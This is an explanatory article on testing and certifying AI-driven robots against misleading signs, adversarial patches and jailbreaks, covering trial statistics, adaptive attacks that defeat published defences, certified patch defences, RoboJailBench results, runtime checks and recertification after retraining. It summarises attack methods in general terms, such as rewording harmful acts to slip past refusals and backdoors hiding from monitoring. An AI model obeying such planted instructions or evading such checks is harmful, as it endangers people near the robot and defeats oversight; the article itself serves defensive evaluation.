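Suppose one of the Korean universities shows its new humanoid 300 misleading signs and the robot ignores them all. The university would have good evidence that the robot resists those signs. A certificate has to support a broader claim, because buyers will rely on it for protection against attackers whose signs no laboratory has seen. It also needs a test that a second laboratory can repeat, with a pass mark fixed in advance.

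A laboratory can attack the robot many times and count how many attacks succeed, or it can try to prove that no attack below a certain size will work. So far, both methods support only narrow claims, though some would be worth including on a certificate.

### How much do 300 trials show?

Assume that every trial has the same chance *p* of a successful attack and that no trial affects another. The chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest success rate that still fits the results is the *p* that solves

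(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

For 300 trials, this gives just under 1 percent. Small tests provide much weaker evidence. A robot that obeys one sign in 20 would get through 20 trials without a mistake more than a third of the time. To allow one failure and still claim a rate below 1 percent, the laboratory needs about 473 trials.

These numbers are achievable. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports 2,000 physical trials of a tabletop robot arm on five tasks, such as opening a drawer and pouring liquid. The trials used printed patches 5 to 20 centimetres across and were arranged so that effects such as motors heating up would not distort the comparison. This is one of the more thorough physical protocols of 2026, but it has no pass mark and covers only one kind of attack on one arm.

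Making the trials independent is harder. A laboratory that shows the robot 30 signs ten times each gets 300 results, but the robot's response may depend largely on the wording of the sign. In the worst case, the results are equivalent to only 30 independent trials, and the attack's true success rate could be almost 10 percent.

Repeating the test elsewhere is also difficult. *AdvScene* (2026) reports that the effect of a printed patch depends on the camera's path, the distance, the position of the target, the patch's apparent size and what else is in view. In Yin and Zhang's simulations, for example, the robot failed 70 to 80 percent of the time when the patch filled 2 percent of the picture, and every time when it filled 5 percent. A repeatable procedure would have to keep all of these conditions the same.

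### Attackers don't choose their signs at random

The 1 percent figure is an average over the signs the laboratory tried, while an attacker needs only one sign that works. Suppose one sign in 500 fools the robot every time. A robot with this weakness would pass a test with 300 randomly chosen signs about 55 percent of the time. An attacker who buys the same robot can try signs at home until one works, then print copies of it. Even though the laboratory's statistics were correct, the attacker's success rate in the warehouse would be close to 100 percent.

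Defences for language models have repeatedly failed against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. These were text attacks on software, so the percentages don't carry over to robots, but a robot that reads signs with a language model has the same kind of weakness.

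A similar thing has happened with patches. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining the image-processing part of a VLA to make it less sensitive to patches, and reports that this worked well. Yin and Zhang then tested that defence with a new patch, which draws the model's attention away from the gripper and the target object. The table shows how often OpenVLA failed its tasks in simulation.

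| In front of the camera | No defence | Defence by Xu and colleagues | Defence by Yin and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.2% | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| Random pattern | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.1% |
| Patch by Xu and colleagues | 100% | 66.8% | 25.7% |
| New patch by Yin and Zhang | 100% | 96.6% | 25.9% |

A laboratory that tested only with random patterns would have found the earlier defence almost perfect. The newer defence did much better, even against a patch that its designers recalculated with full access to the defended model. On the physical arm, it raised the success rate under attack from 23.0 to 67.4 percent, close to the 71.6 percent achieved without a patch. But Yin and Zhang designed both the defence and the hardest attack on it, so an independent tester might well find a better attack.

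A certification scheme could deal with some of this by including the attacker's effort in the pass mark. Laboratories already rate some safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools. Similarly, the example robot might pass if two experienced testers, with a copy of the model and ten working days, fail to find a sign that redirects it in more than 1 trial out of 100 (these figures are invented). Testers differ in skill, so the result would be less repeatable than a measurement of braking distance, but a buyer would still learn far more from it than from a list of last year's patches.

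### What a mathematical proof can cover

A proof could avoid the problem of adaptive attackers because it would cover every attack within stated limits, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and has the classifier label all of them. The most common label becomes the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the picture smaller than a radius *R* can alter that answer:

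R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and *p* is a lower bound on the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution, or bell curve.

The formula follows from a worst-case argument. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance *d*, the probability of the winning label can fall from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), but no further. This value stays above one half, and the label keeps its majority, until *d* reaches σΦ⁻¹(p).

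With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and *R* is about 0.32, on a scale where every colour value lies between 0 and 1. To compare a patch with this radius, we square the change in each value, add up the squares and take the square root. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A patch that changes 1 percent of them by 0.5 has a size of

√(1,505 × 0.5²) ≈ 19

This is about 60 times the guaranteed radius. To cover the patch at the same *p*, σ would have to be about 15, which is 15 times the difference between black and white. No classifier could recognise anything through noise that strong.

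Guaranteeing even a small radius reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of pictures, and within a radius of 3 for only 12 percent. The noise also caused mistakes without any attack, and the classifier tuned for the larger radius labelled only 44 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Later methods have improved on these results, but the guarantee still protects much better against faint changes spread across a whole picture than against a bold pattern in one corner.

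### Proofs designed for patches

Defences against patches limit the area that the attacker can change, and make no assumption about what the attacker puts there. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, apply this idea to robot movements. At each decision, the software goes through these steps:

1. It covers part of the picture with a mask and has the model choose a movement.
2. It adds a second mask, in every position in turn, and has the model choose again each time.
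3. If all of these movements are close to the first one, the robot carries out the first one, and the decision counts as certified.
4. If not, the software moves the first mask and starts again.

The method works because the mask positions overlap. For example, a mask 75 pixels wide that moves 38 pixels at a time will completely cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide in at least one position. The patch cannot have influenced the movement the model chose with the patch covered. Since the robot's actual movement is close to that one, the patch cannot have changed it much either. If no mask position passes, the robot carries out the best movement available, and the whole run counts as uncertified.

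In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 38-pixel patch would fill almost 3 percent of the area, so the guarantee can cover patches large enough to matter. It holds whatever the patch shows, so it would cover a sheet with a printed instruction as well as a noise pattern, provided that the sheet stays small in the picture. However, the sheet on shelf 14 may exceed the size limit as the example robot drives up to it. The guarantee could also fail if there are two separate sheets, because the proof assumes a single patch.

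The results show that the method is far from routine use. In simulation, one model completed 94 percent of its tasks under patch attack with every decision certified, and another completed about 62 percent. A real robot arm succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with a patch, and six of ten with the patch and the defence. The gain from four to six could easily be due to chance, and only three of the six successes were fully certified.

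Lu and colleagues define "close" by measuring how much the masks alter the robot's movements when nobody is attacking it. Their main experiments used a setting that allows up to half of all attack-free runs to miss certification. A looser setting would certify more runs but accept larger differences between movements. The method also needs a lot of computing power. With 64 mask positions, the model must run more than 60 times per decision at best and over 4,000 times at worst.

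Still, a certificate could contain a statement such as "no single patch that fills less than 3 percent of the picture can substantially change the robot's movements." A laboratory could check the proof once and then measure how often the robot's decisions meet the proof's conditions.

### RoboJailBench and the cost of refusing

A benchmark partly solves the repeatability problem by giving every robot maker the same questions and scoring. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for jailbreaks of models that control robots. It derives 18 categories of harm from robot safety standards, accident reports and Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The categories range from collisions and crushing to theft and secret recording.

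Each of the 590 pictures comes with a harmful and a harmless instruction. For a kitchen scene with a water bottle, the harmful instruction is to smash the bottle against the counter, and the harmless one is to put it in a drawer. Without the harmless instructions, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Without any jailbreak, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 refused 88 percent of the harmful instructions and accepted 98 percent of the harmless ones. Of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the largest share of harmful instructions (98 percent) but accepted the smallest share of harmless ones (95 percent).

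Yeke and colleagues then tried four jailbreak methods on the Gemini model. The most effective, which describes a harmful act in terms that don't sound harmful, succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time on four of the six picture collections, and 29 and 37 percent of the time on the other two. Neither of the two defences, RoboGuard and a safety prompt from Google, stopped it reliably. RoboGuard did cut the success rate of another jailbreak, RoboPAIR, from 81 to 31 percent on the benchmark's own pictures. The model still accepted every harmless instruction with RoboGuard, and at least 90 percent in every collection with Google's prompt.

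The benchmark has limits as a certification test. The model gets one still picture and answers only "okay" or "deny", so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can do the harmless jobs it accepts. All the instructions are in English. The four jailbreaks work only through the instruction, so a good score is weak evidence that a model would resist an attack placed in the scene, such as the sheet on shelf 14. Another benchmark, VLA-Risk, covers adversarial changes to what a VLA perceives, and Li and colleagues report that leading models did substantially worse under its attacks.

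Public benchmarks also quickly become less reliable, because developers can train their models on the questions. A certification body could keep part of the test secret and replace it regularly, as examination boards do. Neither RoboJailBench nor VLA-Risk has an agreed pass mark.

### Checks while the robot is running

A maker who can't show that the model resists an attack can add a check that detects the attack or limits its effects. The laboratory can then test the check.

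*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a defense that compares where the robot's arm should appear in the camera picture with where the model locates it. The software calculates the first position from sensors in the joints and finds the second in the model's internal signals. Many patches that work across different tasks disturb the model's perception of the arm, for example by making the model register a second, phantom arm. If the two positions are far apart, the software raises an alarm and masks the suspicious part of the picture.

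On a real robot arm, a patch reduced successful trials from 19 to 5 out of 20. The check detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and with its help the robot completed 16 of them. By the formula for *n* trials, detecting all 20 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 14 percent. The researchers also designed patches to evade the check, but in simulation the ones that escaped detection were about as harmless as random noise.

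Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that the check may miss an attack that changes how the model perceives an object but not how it perceives the arm. The check would probably miss a printed instruction, because the model can read the sheet on shelf 14 and still locate its arm accurately.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In simulation, when the researchers compared an attacked picture with a clean one, the check gave the attacked picture the higher score 95 to 99.9 percent of the time, depending on the attack. But a robot that checks five pictures a second for 16 hours a day makes 288,000 checks, so even if only one clean picture in 1,000 set off the alarm, the robot would have 288 false alarms a day.

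Even a much better check will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a robot meets one attack in 10,000 hours and has one false alarm every 100 hours. Staff would see about 100 false alarms for each genuine one, and might reasonably start to ignore all of them. Nearly all the laser-spoofing alarms in Nagata and colleagues' simulation were genuine, but attacks were far more common there than they would be in a warehouse. A certification test should therefore include long periods of ordinary work, with changing light and people walking past, and set a limit on false alarms per day.

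Checks that limit the robot's actions avoid some of these problems because they don't have to recognise an attack. If the fleet server has sent the robot to the packing table, a simple program can block any movement towards the loading bay, whatever the model has read on the way. A laboratory can test that program without signs or patches, by sending it forbidden commands and confirming that it blocks them. Such checks also make the robot less flexible. They may block a sensible detour when a pallet is in the aisle, and somebody then has to come and help the robot.

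The advantage shrinks when the check itself relies on a learned model. RoboGuard, for instance, translates an instruction into a plan before comparing it with safety rules, and Yeke and colleagues found that the translation sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently". Liu and colleagues warn that a learned model that predicts the results of an action can be wrong with high confidence, which can lead the check to approve a dangerous action. They also note that a series of steps can be dangerous even if each step is safe. For example, a robot may be permitted to pick up a container of solvent, carry it and set it down, but the sequence is dangerous if the robot sets the container on a heater.

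### What happens when the model is retrained?

These results all apply to one set of weights. If the maker of the example robot retrains the VLA, a sign that the old model ignored may mislead the new one, and nobody can calculate this from the size of the change. Weaknesses can also survive retraining. Wang, Xu and Li note that a patch tuned on a public VLA is likely to work on models that others have adapted from it.

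The simplest rule is to repeat the tests for every release. At two minutes a trial, 300 trials take ten hours, which is manageable even if the maker releases a new model every month. But running 300 trials for each of ten kinds of attack in three lighting conditions would take 300 hours. A scheme would probably have to require the full set after major changes and a smaller one after minor changes, and someone would have to decide which changes are minor.

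The *ARC* proposal, from the company Wybe Labs, links a robot's permissions to how it learns. It grades autonomy from A0, for remote control, to A5, for unrestricted operation. A robot can reach A4 if its model is fixed or changes only through tested, numbered releases. A robot that keeps learning on site can reach A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet is normally limited to A2. Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site. It starts as provisional, becomes "earned" after supervised work, and lapses automatically if performance falls below set limits.

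Tying a robot's permission to its current performance is a sensible way to handle frequent updates, but the thresholds *ARC* proposes are weak evidence, and it acknowledges that they have not been empirically validated. For one level, *ARC* suggests at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours. A robot that needed no intervention in 400 hours could still have a true rate of 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. The thresholds also measure ordinary work, so a robot could earn its permission without ever encountering a misleading sign.

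The follow-up paper deals with changes after certification. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, define compliance as a distance:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

*B* is the range of behaviour and surroundings that the certificate covers, and *S(t)* is the robot's state at time *t*. The certificate holds as long as the distance between *S(t)* and *B* is zero or within an agreed margin. For models that change often, the maker and the certifier would agree in advance which changes are allowed, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices with AI. The robot needs a new assessment if its surroundings change, for example because the warehouse starts accepting parcels from the public, even if its software is the same. The next test must also include any confirmed failure.

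That last rule would help security, because a sign that had once fooled the robot would stay in the test for good. The distance is more doubtful because, as Eide and Holt admit, nobody can measure it as a single number, so operators would have to track substitutes such as error rates and version numbers. A backdoor could leave all the behavioural measurements unchanged until its trigger appeared. ARC-2 also sets aside a single bad reading until a second one or other evidence confirms it. This keeps one faulty sensor from restricting a robot for years, but an attacker who puts up a sign once and then removes it may produce only one bad reading.

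Attackers could also target the monitoring system. Eide and Holt point out that false data could force the robot to stop or could hide a real change in its behaviour. They give no measured detection or false-alarm rates and call the lack of empirical validation the framework's most important gap. No authority has adopted either proposal.

### What can a buyer ask for today?

A buyer can make these requests before there is an agreed test. The maker of the example robot could answer most of them with documents that a careful development team should already have.

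| Ask for | A useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| The target of evaluation | The exact model version and its digital fingerprint, the cameras and scanners, and any part of the fleet server that the assessors examined |
| The threat model | Signs, patterns, speech and false sensor signals, with a realistic account of who could place them near the robot |
| Red-team results | The number of trials and successes for each attack, the testers' time and access to the model, and the results without an attack |
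| Retesting after updates | The changes that trigger a retest, the attacks that it repeats and the date by which customers get the results |

The buyer should ask whether the red team knew about the defences and tried to get around them. A report that lists only attacks from published papers is much weaker evidence. The maker may have good reasons to withhold working patches, but it can still disclose the counts and let the buyer's expert see the details in confidence.

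Buyers can also run a small test themselves before signing a contract. The warehouse company could tape 20 printed notes to its shelves, in its own lighting, and give the robot its normal jobs. If the robot obeys even one note, the company has found a weakness, even if the robot is certified. Ignoring all 20 would show only that notes like these probably succeed less than 14 percent of the time.
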